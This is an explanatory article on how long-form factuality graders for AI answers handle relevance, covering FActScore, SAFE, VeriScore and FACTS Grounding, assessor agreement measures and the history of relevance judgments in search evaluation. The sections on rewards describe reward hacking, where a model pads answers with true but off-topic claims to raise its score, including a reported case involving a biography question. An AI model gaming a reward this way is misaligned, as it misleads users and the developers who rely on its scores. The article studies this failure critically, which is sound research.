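# Who decides what counts as relevant when grading AI factuality

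## How is a long AI answer graded for factuality?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs of factual statements. Some of these may be true and others false, so researchers split the answer into short statements, check each one against a source such as Wikipedia or Google Search, and combine the results into a score. Researchers call this long-form factuality evaluation. Developers use the scores to compare models, and some also use them to train models.

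A statement can be true and still not help to answer the question. A relevance judgment is a decision about whether an item (a document, a fact or a statement in an answer) helps to answer a given question. The person or model that makes the judgment is called an assessor. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have studied these judgments since the 1960s, including how often assessors disagree. Graders of AI answers also rely on relevance judgments, and often have a language model make them using a short prompt.

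### One biography, ten claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that later graders mostly follow. They asked three commercial AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Human annotators broke each biography into short statements of one fact each, and other annotators checked those statements against English Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A typical biography contained 26 to 41 facts and cost about $4 to check by hand, so the team also built an automatic version that uses language models in place of the annotators.

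*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the method to a wider range of questions and used Google Search for evidence. VERISCORE and an earlier grader, SAFE, are still standard points of comparison for newer graders, such as the one proposed in *ElementCheck* (2026).

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Leon Wildes, a New York immigration lawyer, and a model returns the following answer, invented here with deliberate mistakes:

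> Leon Wildes was an American immigration lawyer. He was born in Ohio in 1931. He founded the law firm Wildes & Weinberg, which opened in 1965. In the 1970s he represented John Lennon in deportation proceedings. He served as national president of the American Immigration Lawyers Association and taught at the Cardozo School of Law. He collected Beatles records and died in 2022.

The first step in grading is to extract claims from the answer. In VeriScore, a language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with the neighboring sentences as context, and writes out each claim as a short factual statement that makes sense on its own. For example, it replaces "he" with "Leon Wildes". VeriScore instructs the model to skip opinions, advice and hypothetical cases, because no source could confirm them.

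Next comes retrieval. VeriScore sends the text of each claim to Google as a search query and keeps the title, link and short excerpt of up to ten results. A language model then compares the claim with those results and assigns a label. A claim is "supported" if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none, and "contradicted" if some of the evidence conflicts with a part of it. The label is "inconclusive" if the evidence is silent on some part or points both ways. For the Wildes biography, the outcome could look like this:

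| Claim about Leon Wildes | What the evidence shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He was an American immigration lawyer | Agrees | Supported |
| He was born in Ohio | Pennsylvania | Contradicted |
| He was born in 1931 | 1933 | Contradicted |
| He founded Wildes & Weinberg | Agrees | Supported |
| His firm opened in 1965 | 1960 | Contradicted |
| He represented John Lennon in deportation proceedings in the 1970s | Agrees | Supported |
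| He was national president of the American Immigration Lawyers Association | Agrees | Supported |
| He taught at the Cardozo School of Law | Agrees | Supported |
| He collected Beatles records | No mention | Inconclusive |
| He died in 2022 | 2024 | Contradicted |

A share of five supported claims in ten is not unusual. Human annotators working for Song and colleagues checked 320 claims from real model answers and found 55% supported. Some of the others were too general to look up.

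### Precision, detail level and F1@K

The last step is to calculate factual precision, the share of an answer's claims labeled as supported. Here that is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Contradicted and inconclusive claims lower the score equally. Every claim has the same weight, so the year the firm opened counts as much as the Lennon case.

Precision doesn't measure how much an answer contains. If the model had stopped after its first sentence, it would have scored 100%. One remedy is to also report the detail level, which is the number of supported claims: 5 for the full biography and 1 for the single sentence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports both precision and detail level.

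Another remedy is to fold both into one score. Song and colleagues use a measure from SAFE called F1@K, where K is a target number of supported claims, set in their case from the typical length of models' own answers. If an answer has S supported claims out of N, then

- precision is P = S / N,
- recall is R = S / K, capped at 1,
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if no claim is supported.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With K set at 8, the Wildes biography has a recall of 5/8, or 0.625, and an F1@K of 0.56. The one-sentence answer has perfect precision but a recall of only 1/8, so its F1@K is 0.22.

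F1@K therefore penalizes answers that are too short, but it does much less to discourage answers padded with irrelevant claims. Suppose the model leaves all five unsupported claims in the biography and adds ten true statements about American immigration law, such as the name of the agency that handles citizenship applications. Then 15 of the 20 claims are supported, and precision rises from 50% to 75%.

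| Answer | Supported / total | Precision | Detail level | F1@K (K = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | 1 / 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.22 |
| Full biography | 5 / 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Full biography plus ten true off-topic claims | 15 / 20 | 75% | 15 | 0.86 |

The longer answer scores higher than the original biography on all three measures, even though it tells the reader nothing more about Wildes and still gives the wrong birthplace. Precision can also rise above 75%. Adding n true claims changes it from S/N to (S + n)/(N + n), which approaches 100% as n grows, and ninety such claims would bring the biography to 95%. A filler claim is a supported claim that does not address the question. Padding means adding claims that are filler, obvious, or repetitions of earlier ones.

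### From score to reward

On a leaderboard, a padded answer makes one model look better than it is. The consequences are larger if developers use the score for training, because the score then changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program assigns each one a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely.

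A common version of this procedure comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the idea as comparing multiple answers to a single question. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program scores each one. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The original method subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the spread of scores within the group, while Chen and colleagues only subtract the average.

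During training, the model writes four answers to each prompt. If four biographies of Wildes had precision of 50%, 55%, 60% and 75%, and precision were the whole reward, the average would be 60%. Training would then make the first two answers less likely, have no effect on the third, and strongly favor the fourth. If the fourth answer is the padded one, the model becomes slightly more likely to pad, and this effect adds up over thousands of prompts.

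The usual training objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes this objective for two factuality rewards, one of them based on VeriScore. The penalty slows all changes to the model, not specifically those that affect relevance.

Slow grading long hindered this kind of training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searching and checking in parallel, which made the score fast enough to use during training.

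Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish the true objective, which nobody can compute directly, from the proxy that stands in for it during training. The two tend to rise together early in training, but under strong optimization the model can move toward answers that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues count excessive length among the most common forms of reward hacking. A model can do all this without intending to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also counts the neglect of unmeasured qualities as reward hacking, and relevance is such a quality whenever the reward counts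 only true claims.

Chen and colleagues saw a real counterpart to the Wildes example in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model called him an immigration attorney, remarked that details about his work were hard to find, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail. This one anecdote shows that the behavior can occur in practice, but not how often it does.

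### Where relevance enters

One response is to give no credit for off-topic claims. A grading step that does this is a relevance filter, and today's graders have different rules for it. Even with a perfect filter, a grader must either delete off-topic claims or keep them in the total without credit. Deleting the ten immigration-law claims returns the padded biography's precision to 5 out of 10, or 50%, so the padding has no effect on the score. Keeping them in the total lowers precision to 5 out of 20, or 25%, which penalizes the padding.

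Real filters are imperfect because many claims are borderline. The claim "Deferred action lets some deportable people stay in the United States" looks like general immigration law, but a good biography might well explain the policy because Wildes uncovered the government's unpublished practice behind it while defending Lennon. Whether the claim is kept would depend on how strict the assessor is.

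Relevance also determines what a complete answer should contain. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but says she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen. Precision doesn't measure this omission, and F1@K can reflect it only by accident, because K is a number of claims and any true claims count toward it. Somebody has to list the facts that belong in the answer to find what is missing.

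*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) builds such a list automatically. Its method retrieves documents on the question, extracts the facts in them, and uses a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5, once for relevance to the question and once for how central it is to the topic. The highest-rated facts form the list, and recall is the share of them that the answer covers. These subjective ratings therefore determine which omissions can lower the score. For Wildes, the Lennon case would clearly belong on the list, but it is less clear whether his work for a refugee aid society in 1959 would. According to the paper, most evaluation still focuses on precision, so many graders involve no decision about which facts an answer should include.

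Graders also make a less visible judgment about relevance when they look for evidence, because search engines return many results that don't bear on the claim. Song and colleagues had annotators mark whether each search result supported or contradicted a claim. Even among the first five results, which were the most useful, only a little over 30% did either. If the search misses the one informative page, a true claim is labeled inconclusive and precision falls, even though the model made no mistake. Once the annotators had the evidence, they agreed fairly well on the label, with all three giving the same verdict on 82% of a shared set of 50 claims.

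### Measuring agreement between assessors

Because relevance is a matter of judgment, it helps to know how often two assessors would reach the same decision. Suppose assessors A and B each go through the 20 claims of the padded biography and mark which ones are relevant to a request for Wildes's life story. Truth plays no part here: "born in Ohio" is false but relevant. They might disagree over the Beatles records or the year the firm opened. Their invented totals are as follows:

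| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: relevant** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **A: not relevant** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 14 of the 20 claims, or 70%. This overstates how well they agree, because two people marking claims at random would also agree fairly often. Researchers therefore prefer other measures. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports two of them side by side for search results.

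Overlap is the number of items that both assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. Here that is 8 / (8 + 4 + 2), or 0.57.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. A marks 60% of the claims as relevant and B marks 50%. If they did so independently, they would agree on "relevant" 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time and on "not relevant" 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time, which makes 50% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

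κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. As a rule of thumb, the Stanford NLP Group's *Assessing relevance*, part of a retrieval textbook, rates a kappa above 0.8 as good, 0.67 to 0.8 as fair, and anything lower as a doubtful basis for an evaluation. The textbook calculates chance agreement slightly differently, by pooling the two assessors' totals, which would give 0.39 here.

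The two measures can diverge sharply. If the answer contained another 80 plainly off-topic claims that both assessors rejected, overlap would remain at 0.57, but kappa would rise from 0.40 ("doubtful") to 0.69 ("fair"). The assessors would still disagree about the same six claims. A kappa for relevance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many easy rejections it includes.

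## Who decides which claims are relevant in today's graders?

Most graders in use today build on a few tools published between 2023 and early 2025. In FActScore, hired annotators decided which claims were relevant. SAFE had a language model decide instead, and VeriScore dropped the relevance decision. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, has three language models decide whether the answer as a whole addresses the request. In every case, the tool's designers first wrote a rule for the assessor to follow, and the same answer can score very differently under different rules.

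### Checkable, on topic or needed

The rules mix three questions. Is the claim checkable, meaning that a source could show it to be true or false? Is it on topic? Does the person who asked need it? Suppose someone asks "Who was Leon Wildes?" and a model gives this answer, again invented:

> Leon Wildes represented John Lennon, a former member of the Beatles, in deportation proceedings. Wildes was born in Ohio. His career was inspiring. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services handles citizenship applications.

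| Claim | Checkable? | On topic? | Needed? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wildes represented John Lennon in deportation proceedings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. John Lennon was a member of the Beatles | Yes | Loosely | By few readers | Yes |
| 3. Wildes was born in Ohio | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it were right | No |
| 4. Wildes's career was inspiring | No | Yes | No | Matter of opinion |
| 5. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services handles citizenship applications | Yes | No | No | Yes |

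The answer to the third question depends most on the reader. Most people who ask about Wildes know who the Beatles were, but someone who doesn't would need claim 2 to see why the case was famous.

Even deciding whether a sentence contains a factual claim takes judgment. For *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators make this decision for each of 6,490 sentences from AI answers. When the annotators first practiced, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.44. They then discussed their disagreements, and by the last round it had reached 0.72. Metropolitansky and Larson treat this decision as separate from "check-worthiness", or whether a claim deserves the effort of checking.

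### FActScore: hired annotators

Min and colleagues hired freelancers with fact-checking experience, paid them $15 to $25 an hour, and gave each a two-hour qualification test. A freelancer labeled every fact in a biography as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Irrelevant facts were those "clearly not related to the prompt". According to the written instructions, such a fact "will have to be deleted regardless of its correctness". Excluding refusals, the freelancers labeled as irrelevant about 14% of InstructGPT's facts, 10% of ChatGPT's, and 16% of PerplexityAI's, which searches the web before it answers.

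The "irrelevant" label covered two different situations. In a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia, a model said she had appeared in several TV shows. The annotators found no support for one of these appearances, so they marked the further fact that the program was a TV show as irrelevant. They marked the same kind of fact about another program as supported, because Garcia had appeared in it. In the other situation, the text was about the wrong subject. Asked about John Estes, a model described the actor William Estes, so every fact in the sentence was irrelevant. Such off-topic sentences were rare for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but about a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained them, because the system often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

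Although the instructions speak of deletion, the published scores count irrelevant facts as failures. ChatGPT's score of 58.3%, for example, comes out only if the irrelevant ones stay in the total. Dropping them would change the results considerably:

| System | Published score | Approximate score without irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85% |

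The ranking stays the same, but PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 points to about 21. A penalty seems fair for PerplexityAI's copied search results, but it is harder to defend in the Garcia case, where the model loses credit for the appearance it got wrong and again for a harmless fact about the program.

The automated version of FActScore has no relevance label. A language model labels each fact only as true or false, using passages from the Wikipedia page of the person described. A true statement about immigration law may be marked false because Wildes's page doesn't mention it, or true because the judging model learned it in training. The choice of source thus acts as a crude, unintended relevance filter. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, still divides the number of supported facts by the number of all facts generated.

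### SAFE: a language model with a definition

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, used language models to do the annotators' work. Their system, SAFE, splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. It then uses a model to "determine relevance of individual facts" before it searches Google for evidence. The relevance prompt replaces the word "relevant" with a meaningless placeholder and defines that placeholder, which is meant to make the model apply the given definition instead of the word's usual meaning. The researchers therefore define relevance, and the model applies their definition to one claim at a time.

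SAFE drops the claims that fail its relevance check and calculates F1@K from the rest, so an irrelevant claim, even a false one, affects neither precision nor recall. Since the relevance check comes before the search, SAFE doesn't check whether the dropped claims are true.

SAFE's scores still influence how researchers train models. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods for factuality. One, FactAlign, uses SAFE's F1@K, with K set at 100, to sort answers into desirable and undesirable ones. The paper lists SAFE among the metrics that credit claims regardless of relevance, even though it also describes SAFE's relevance check.

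### VeriScore: checkable claims only

Song and colleagues replaced the relevance check with a stricter rule for extracting claims. Each claim must be "verifiable against reliable external world knowledge" and describe a single event or state. The prompt includes the question, mainly so that the extraction model can fill in names, places and dates that the answer leaves out.

One of the prompt's worked examples comes close to a relevance decision. Someone asks how trees know when to stop growing, and the reply begins with the remark that this is a big problem with tomato plants. The correct output is "No verifiable claim." The remark is off topic, but the rule excludes it because it contains nothing to check. The prompt has no instruction to skip a true, specific claim about tomatoes.

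VeriScore defines what counts as checkable, and an extraction model applies that definition. Nobody decides what is on topic, so the model under evaluation earns credit for any true statement it includes.

This rule is now widely used. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster grader, builds on VeriScore and its definition of a verifiable claim, and Jafari and colleagues use VeriScore's extraction procedure to measure precision. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. It describes the recall half of the score as a measure of helpfulness, although claim 5 raises recall as much as claim 1 does.

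### FACTS Grounding: a verdict on the whole answer

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the decision from single claims to whole answers. The benchmark has 1,719 tasks, each with a document and a request that the model must fulfill using only that document. Three judging models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) rate an answer as eligible if it "sufficiently addresses the user's request" and as accurate if the document supports every claim that needs support, so a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate.

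Under the eligibility prompt, the judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance, and checks the answer against each one, using another model's answer as a baseline. The judge then gives one of three verdicts, "No Issues", "Minor Issue(s)" or "Major Issue(s)". An answer is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues. Jacovi and colleagues chose this lenient rule to keep the benchmark focused on grounding while removing the worst answers. If an answer is ineligible, the whole answer counts as inaccurate. The rule lowered final scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

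The designers worried more about evasive answers than padded ones. In one of their examples, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy as described in a report, and the model replies that wind energy is renewable and clean but "has some challenges too". The reply is accurate but nearly useless. Of the four rules, eligibility comes closest to checking whether readers got what they needed, but an answer that fulfills the request and then goes off topic would probably remain eligible.

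*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark in December 2025, with the same tasks but updated judging models. The new judges could therefore give the same answer a different verdict.

### Dropping a claim or counting it as a failure

The table below applies each rule to the five claims about Wildes. It assumes that human annotators and SAFE's model both mark claim 5 as off topic and keep the other four. FActScore and SAFE have no separate rule for opinions, so claim 4 counts as unsupported. For FACTS Grounding, the table also assumes that the user supplied a profile of Wildes that gives his birthplace as Pennsylvania.

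| Grader | What it does with claim 5 | Score with claim 5 | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, human annotators | Counts it as a failure | 2/5 = 40% | 2/4 = 50% |
| FActScore, automated | Labels it true or false | 40% or 60% | 2/4 = 50% |
| SAFE | Drops it | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| VeriScore | Credits it | 3/4 = 75% | 2/3 = 67% |
| FACTS Grounding | Looks for it in the profile | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

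The off-topic sentence lowers the model's score by 10 points with FActScore's annotators, doesn't change it in SAFE, and raises it by 8 points in VeriScore. If K is 4, the full answer's F1@K equals its precision, which is 50% in SAFE and 75% in VeriScore. Every grader that scores individual claims gives full credit for the fact that Lennon was a Beatle, because none of them checks whether the reader needs it.

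In FACTS Grounding, the wrong birthplace alone makes the answer fail. Correcting it would not help if claim 5 remained, because a profile of Wildes is unlikely to mention which agency handles citizenship applications. If the profile did mention this, claim 5 would pass regardless of its relevance to the question.

An assessor's mistakes also affect the score differently depending on whether the grader drops rejected claims or counts them as failures. Without claim 5, four claims remain, and two of them are supported. If the assessor wrongly rejects claim 1, the score falls to 1/3 (33%) when the grader drops the claim and to 1/4 (25%) when it counts the claim as a failure. If the assessor rejects claim 3, the false birthplace, dropping it raises the score to 2/3 (67%), while counting it as a failure leaves the score at 50%. Dropping therefore lowers the score less when the assessor rejects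 a supported claim, but it also lets a false claim go unpenalized, which matters more when the score is used as a reward in training.

### Should graders check relevance at all?

Song and colleagues made the most detailed case against relevance checks. They ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts, and the relevance check discarded 11% of 211 claims, or about 23. Of these, 58% (about 13) were in fact relevant. The other ten or so were tautologies, such as "Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace", or were not claims at all, so the check removed no real claims that were off topic.

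Song and colleagues also doubted that the check was needed. Wei and colleagues had illustrated the need for it with a model that is asked about the Eiffel Tower and states that the Nile is in Egypt, but Song and colleagues never saw this kind of behavior in their experiments. A stricter extraction rule would have kept out the tautologies anyway, so the check was unnecessary. It was also slow and expensive. SAFE's pipeline took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4, and the fixed text of the revision and relevance prompts alone cost about $1.70.

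A false aside can mislead a reader as easily as a false statement on the main topic, which is another reason to check every claim. A grader that discards asides before looking for evidence will miss the false ones.

Others have reached similar conclusions. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) calls SAFE's relevance filtering unnecessary. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) call separate checks and revisions of claims a "redundant legacy practice", because the models that extract claims have improved so much. They found that SAFE had discarded the definition of a priori knowledge from an answer that compared a priori and a posteriori knowledge. They object to a separate step, but their own grader still lets a model decide what is relevant, because the extraction model can label claims "irrelevant" as it extracts them.

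Song and colleagues' evidence is thin, however. It consists of about 23 removed claims, and they judged for themselves which were relevant. Their main example is also debatable. Someone asked what the insides of the most beautifully decorated castles looked like and whether a few castles were especially beautiful. A human answer named Castello Maniace in Sicily, and SAFE discarded the claim that it was built from 1232 to 1239. The castle is on topic, but a strict assessor could say that its construction dates don't help this reader.

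Their larger human study doesn't settle the matter either, because the researchers left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. They complained about trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", some of which the check might have removed.

The claim that models stay on topic is the weakest part of the case. In 2023, Min and colleagues found off-topic sentences in about a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies. More recently, Amatya and colleagues filtered irrelevant claims out of their evaluation, and precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every training method whose models gave long answers. If they counted the irrelevant claims as failures, 4% to 15% of all claims were true but irrelevant. If they excluded those claims from the count, the share must have been higher, because excluding a true claim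 lowers precision less than counting it as a failure does.

Both sides could be right about the texts they studied. A filter might wrongly reject 5% of relevant claims and correctly reject 80% of irrelevant ones. If only 1 claim in 100 is irrelevant, that filter will reject about six relevant claims for every irrelevant one, much as Song and colleagues observed. If 15 in 100 are irrelevant, it will reject about 12 irrelevant claims and 4 relevant ones.

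## How much do people disagree about relevance, and whose judgment counts?

Song and colleagues themselves decided which of the claims SAFE had rejected were relevant, and other people might have decided differently. Tests of search systems in the 1950s also depended on relevance judgments, and two competent people often disagreed.

### One assessor for each question

A test collection consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of questions, and a list of relevance judgments that links each question to the documents that help answer it. Researchers run a search system on the questions and compare its results with the list. They can reuse the list to test other systems without hiring people to judge relevance again. Cyril Cleverdon's group at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, established this method in the 1960s.

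The best-known series of such tests is TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. NIST sends documents and questions to research teams, and the teams send back ranked lists of documents. Assessors then judge a pool of the top documents from these lists. In the early years, each question came with a narrative that spelled out what would count as relevant, much as the definition in SAFE's prompt does. For a question about the impact of foreign textile imports on the US textile industry, the narrative explained that the impact could be positive or negative and that textile research counted as part of the industry.

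At TREC, the person who invented the question decides which documents are relevant. *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) describes relevance as "fuzzy and time-sensitive and context-sensitive and idiosyncratic", but adds that researchers take one person's decision and "declare that to be the truth".

Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, traces the reliance on a single assessor to a failed test in the early 1950s. Two groups with rival indexing systems each indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests, and judged the results. One group found 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but the two sets had little in common. Even after each group reviewed the other's choices and accepted some of them, they agreed on only 30.9%, and the test collapsed. According to Saracevic, later researchers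 drew the lesson "Never, ever use more than a single judge". Using a single assessor means every system is graded against the same judgments, but it doesn't show how much another assessor's judgments would have differed.

### How much assessors disagree

Later studies set out to measure the disagreement. In 1968, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had eight librarians or students write 48 questions and judge which of 1,268 abstracts on library and information science were relevant to them. Each person then did the same for six questions that someone else had written. The writer of a question and the second assessor agreed on 30% of the relevant abstracts.

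The most cited study is Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000). For each question in the fourth TREC, two additional assessors rejudged up to 200 documents that the question's author had called relevant and 200 that the author had rejected. The overlap between any two assessors was between 0.42 and 0.49, and the overlap among all three was 0.30. Adding an assessor shrinks the overlap because one dissenter is enough to remove a document from the shared set. In a second experiment, assessors at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 questions from the sixth TREC. Their overlap with NIST's assessors was 0.33.

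Voorhees also expressed the disagreement as a limit on search systems. If one assessor's choices are scored against another's, as if the first were a search system, precision and recall are both about 65%. This fits the overlaps above. If both assessors select n documents and have 0.65n in common, together they select 2n − 0.65n = 1.35n different documents, so the overlap is 0.65 / 1.35, or about 0.48.

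Cormack and Grossman (2017) dispute that 65% is the practical ceiling. They work on technology-assisted review, in which software learns from a reviewer's decisions and looks for similar documents, and they cite reports of considerably higher precision and recall. Such results are possible even though people disagree about relevance, because software that learns from one reviewer can match that reviewer better than a second person would.

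More recent test collections use short web queries without narratives, which leaves more room for interpretation. Parry and colleagues had eight retrieval researchers rejudge passages for 43 such queries from TREC 2019. With each passage counted as either relevant or not, the new assessors' overlap with the original ones was 0.45 to 0.48, and Cohen's kappa was only about 0.3. Overlap between pairs of new assessors was much higher, at 0.71 to 0.89, so part of the disagreement seems to come from the setting in which people judge.

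Averages also hide large differences between questions. In *Overview of EIREX 2010* (Urbano, Marrero and colleagues, 2012), pairs of computer science students judged about 100 web pages for each of 16 questions about computing, and two faculty members judged the pages for a seventeenth. The average overlap was 0.42, but it ranged from 0.11 to 0.76. In the worst case, one student judged relevant every page that the other had, plus eight times as many others. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the researchers had planted pages on unrelated subjects as a check, and only one of 326 judgments on those pages was "relevant".

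| Study | Who judged | Agreement on relevant items |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the early 1950s | Two rival indexing groups | 31% |
| Lesk and Salton | The person who asked and a second assessor | 30% |
| Voorhees, fourth TREC | The question's author and two others | 42–49% in pairs, 30% for all three |
| Voorhees, sixth TREC | NIST and Waterloo assessors | 33% |
| Urbano and colleagues | Mostly pairs of students | 42% |
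| Parry and colleagues | The original assessors and new ones | 45–48% |

The figures are only roughly comparable because, as Saracevic warns, the studies didn't use standard measures or methods.

Some of the disagreement is about strictness, as with the two students, and some comes from reading the same question differently. One of Parry and colleagues' queries was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and needed only the types linked to cerebral palsy, and so rejected almost every passage. Both readings are reasonable. Similarly, a law student and a Beatles fan could both ask who Leon Wildes was and need different facts about him.

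People don't even agree reliably with their own earlier judgments. In a 1964 study that Saracevic describes, 46 technical professionals marked which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then did so again a month later. Their two sets of judgments agreed 54% of the time when the professionals saw the full documents.

Assessors tend to agree about what is irrelevant. When nine master's students rejudged 5,271 TREC documents in 2002, they rejected 25% of those TREC had called relevant but accepted only 1% of those TREC had rejected. Most of the disagreement was over borderline documents that the first assessor had marked relevant.

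### Why the ranking of systems barely changes

Stephen Harter, an information scientist, argued in 1996 that researchers could no longer assume disagreements about relevance were harmless. He wrote that relevance judgments were "anything but stable" and that changing them would obviously change precision and recall. He complained that experimenters had met such criticism with "mostly silence".

Lesk and Salton scored three search methods against four lists of relevant items: those the askers accepted, those the second assessors accepted, those both accepted, and those either accepted. The methods ranked in the same order every time. Cleverdon found much the same in 1970 with 19 indexing methods and three new expert assessors. Harter knew of these studies but mostly dismissed them because they didn't involve real users.

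Voorhees repeated the test on a larger scale, with 33 systems from the fourth TREC and 74 from the sixth. With three assessors for each of 48 questions, there are 3^48 ways to choose one assessor per question, and each choice gives a complete list of judgments. Voorhees ranked the systems under many such lists and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. If C pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in the opposite order, then

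τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. NIST reported an average of 0.938, which means that about 16 of the 528 pairs among the 33 systems changed order. NIST found similar results with other questions, other measures and other kinds of assessors, and when groups judged instead of individuals.

Factuality graders judge short statements, so TREC's question-answering tests are a closer comparison than its document searches. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives results for the eighth TREC's question-answering tests, where several people had judged each answer. Rankings that used one assessor per question had an average tau of 0.963 with each other and a tau of 0.956 with the ranking based on adjudicated judgments, in which the assessors' disagreements had been settled. Parry and colleagues obtained 0.88 to 0.90 for their web queries, even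 though they scored passages on four grades of relevance, which lowered the assessors' agreement much further.

Rankings can be this stable because a difference between assessors often affects all systems alike. A strict assessor, for example, lowers every system's score but leaves the order intact. This is why Voorhees stresses in the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that only comparisons are meaningful and that the absolute score changes with the assessor. Another reason, from Lesk and Salton, is that their assessors disagreed mainly about documents far down the ranked lists. The top results, which count most toward the score, closely matched the question and were easier to judge.

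An assessor's personal quirks that favor one system on one question tend to favor another system on the next. Suppose system A is better than system B by a gap g, and the assessor's quirks add a random error with standard deviation s to the gap measured on each question. If the errors are independent, the average error over n questions has a standard deviation of s/√n. The following table shows how often the quirks alone would put the worse system ahead, assuming that s is 20 points and the errors are normally distributed.

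| True gap | 7 questions | 50 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25% | 4% | Almost never |
| 1 point | 45% | 36% | 13% |

### When a different assessor changes the winner

The table also shows that the choice of assessor can decide which system ranks first when there are few questions or the systems score closely. Wallis and Thom compared two search methods on seven questions in 1996, with assessors who agreed on 48% of the relevant documents. The better method depended on whose judgments they used, although the scores were always close. In 1992, Burgin compared six ways of representing documents on 100 questions, using four sets of judgments. He found no noticeable differences in the averages but many on individual questions. Saracevic concludes that averaging may explain why rankings stay stable when the assessors change. Reinforcement learning compares several answers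 to one question at a time, so stable rankings over many questions aren't enough to show that a grader is safe to use as a reward.

Averaging doesn't help when an assessor's errors all favor the same system. For example, two models might each answer 50 questions and be scored on the number of relevant claims per answer. Model A always gives 8 claims that the reader needs, while Model B gives 6 such claims and 6 loosely related ones.

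| Assessor | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only what the reader needs | 8 | 6 |
| Lenient: also accepts loosely related claims | 8 | 12 |
| Harsh: rejects a quarter of the needed claims too | 6 | 4.5 |

The harsh assessor makes many mistakes but still correctly ranks A first. The lenient assessor wrongly ranks B first on every question, so adding questions would only make that ranking look more certain.

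Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff studied such systematic errors in 2010. They described several types of bad assessor, including the unenthusiastic, the pessimistic and the lazy, according to *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (Demeester, Aly and colleagues, 2015). These types matter most when researchers replace trained and supervised assessors with anonymous online workers. Carterette and Soboroff found that systematic errors can change the ranking of systems even when assessors agree on most labels. If a careful assessor finds 90 of 100 documents irrelevant, a lazy one who rejects all 100 unread will agree on 90% of them, although Cohen's kappa would be 0. One remedy they proposed was to rejudge certain items.

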